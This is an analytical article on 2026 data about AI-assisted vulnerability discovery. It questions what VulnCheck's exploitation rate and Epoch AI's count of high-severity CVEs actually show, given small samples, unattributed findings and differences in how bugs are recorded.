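In a report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that finders had attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the period was about the same, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on the report, although its headline, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, could give the impression that AI finds unusually harmless flaws.

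With only 14 cases among the 1,061 vulnerabilities, the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 2.2% (95% Wilson interval), so a moderate difference from other vulnerabilities could easily go unnoticed. Many of the 1,061 were also very recent. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median delay between the CVE record and known exploitation was 80 days, so a flaw published in June had little time to appear in the count.

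The exploitation rate also depends heavily on which software attackers target. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in that period, regardless of who found them, were in software for managing websites. An agent that finds very difficult bugs in encryption libraries could therefore have a lower exploitation rate than one that finds easy bugs in website software.

VulnCheck's comparison between AI and other finders is also imprecise. Its attributions come from its own records of Anthropic's findings and from data collected by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. If someone found a flaw with AI but didn't say so in the report, the flaw is counted as a non-AI finding. In Stenberg's experience, almost every report to curl involves AI to some degree, which suggests that there may be many such flaws.

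The research group Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports that these organisations published about 1,500 CVEs of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI attributes the rise to AI-driven discoveries. Given what Mozilla, Google and others have reported, that is very likely the main cause.

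But the count doesn't show how good the agents are, because it would also rise if organisations spent more on searching with the same tools or published a backlog. It also depends on how organisations record bugs. Mozilla used three records for 316 bugs, while OpenSSL used 12 for 12, so Mozilla could have added more than 300 records without finding more bugs, by giving each bug its own record. The month of publication can also be well after the discovery. AISLE reported one of the OpenSSL flaws more than four months before it became public.

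The worldwide total of CVE records has also grown quickly. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 for 2026 up to 29 October, which is 125.3%, or about 49,000 records, more than at the same date in 2025. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 records to AI in the first half of 2026. Even allowing for the different periods, either most AI-assisted discoveries are not publicly credited to AI, or much of the increase has other causes.
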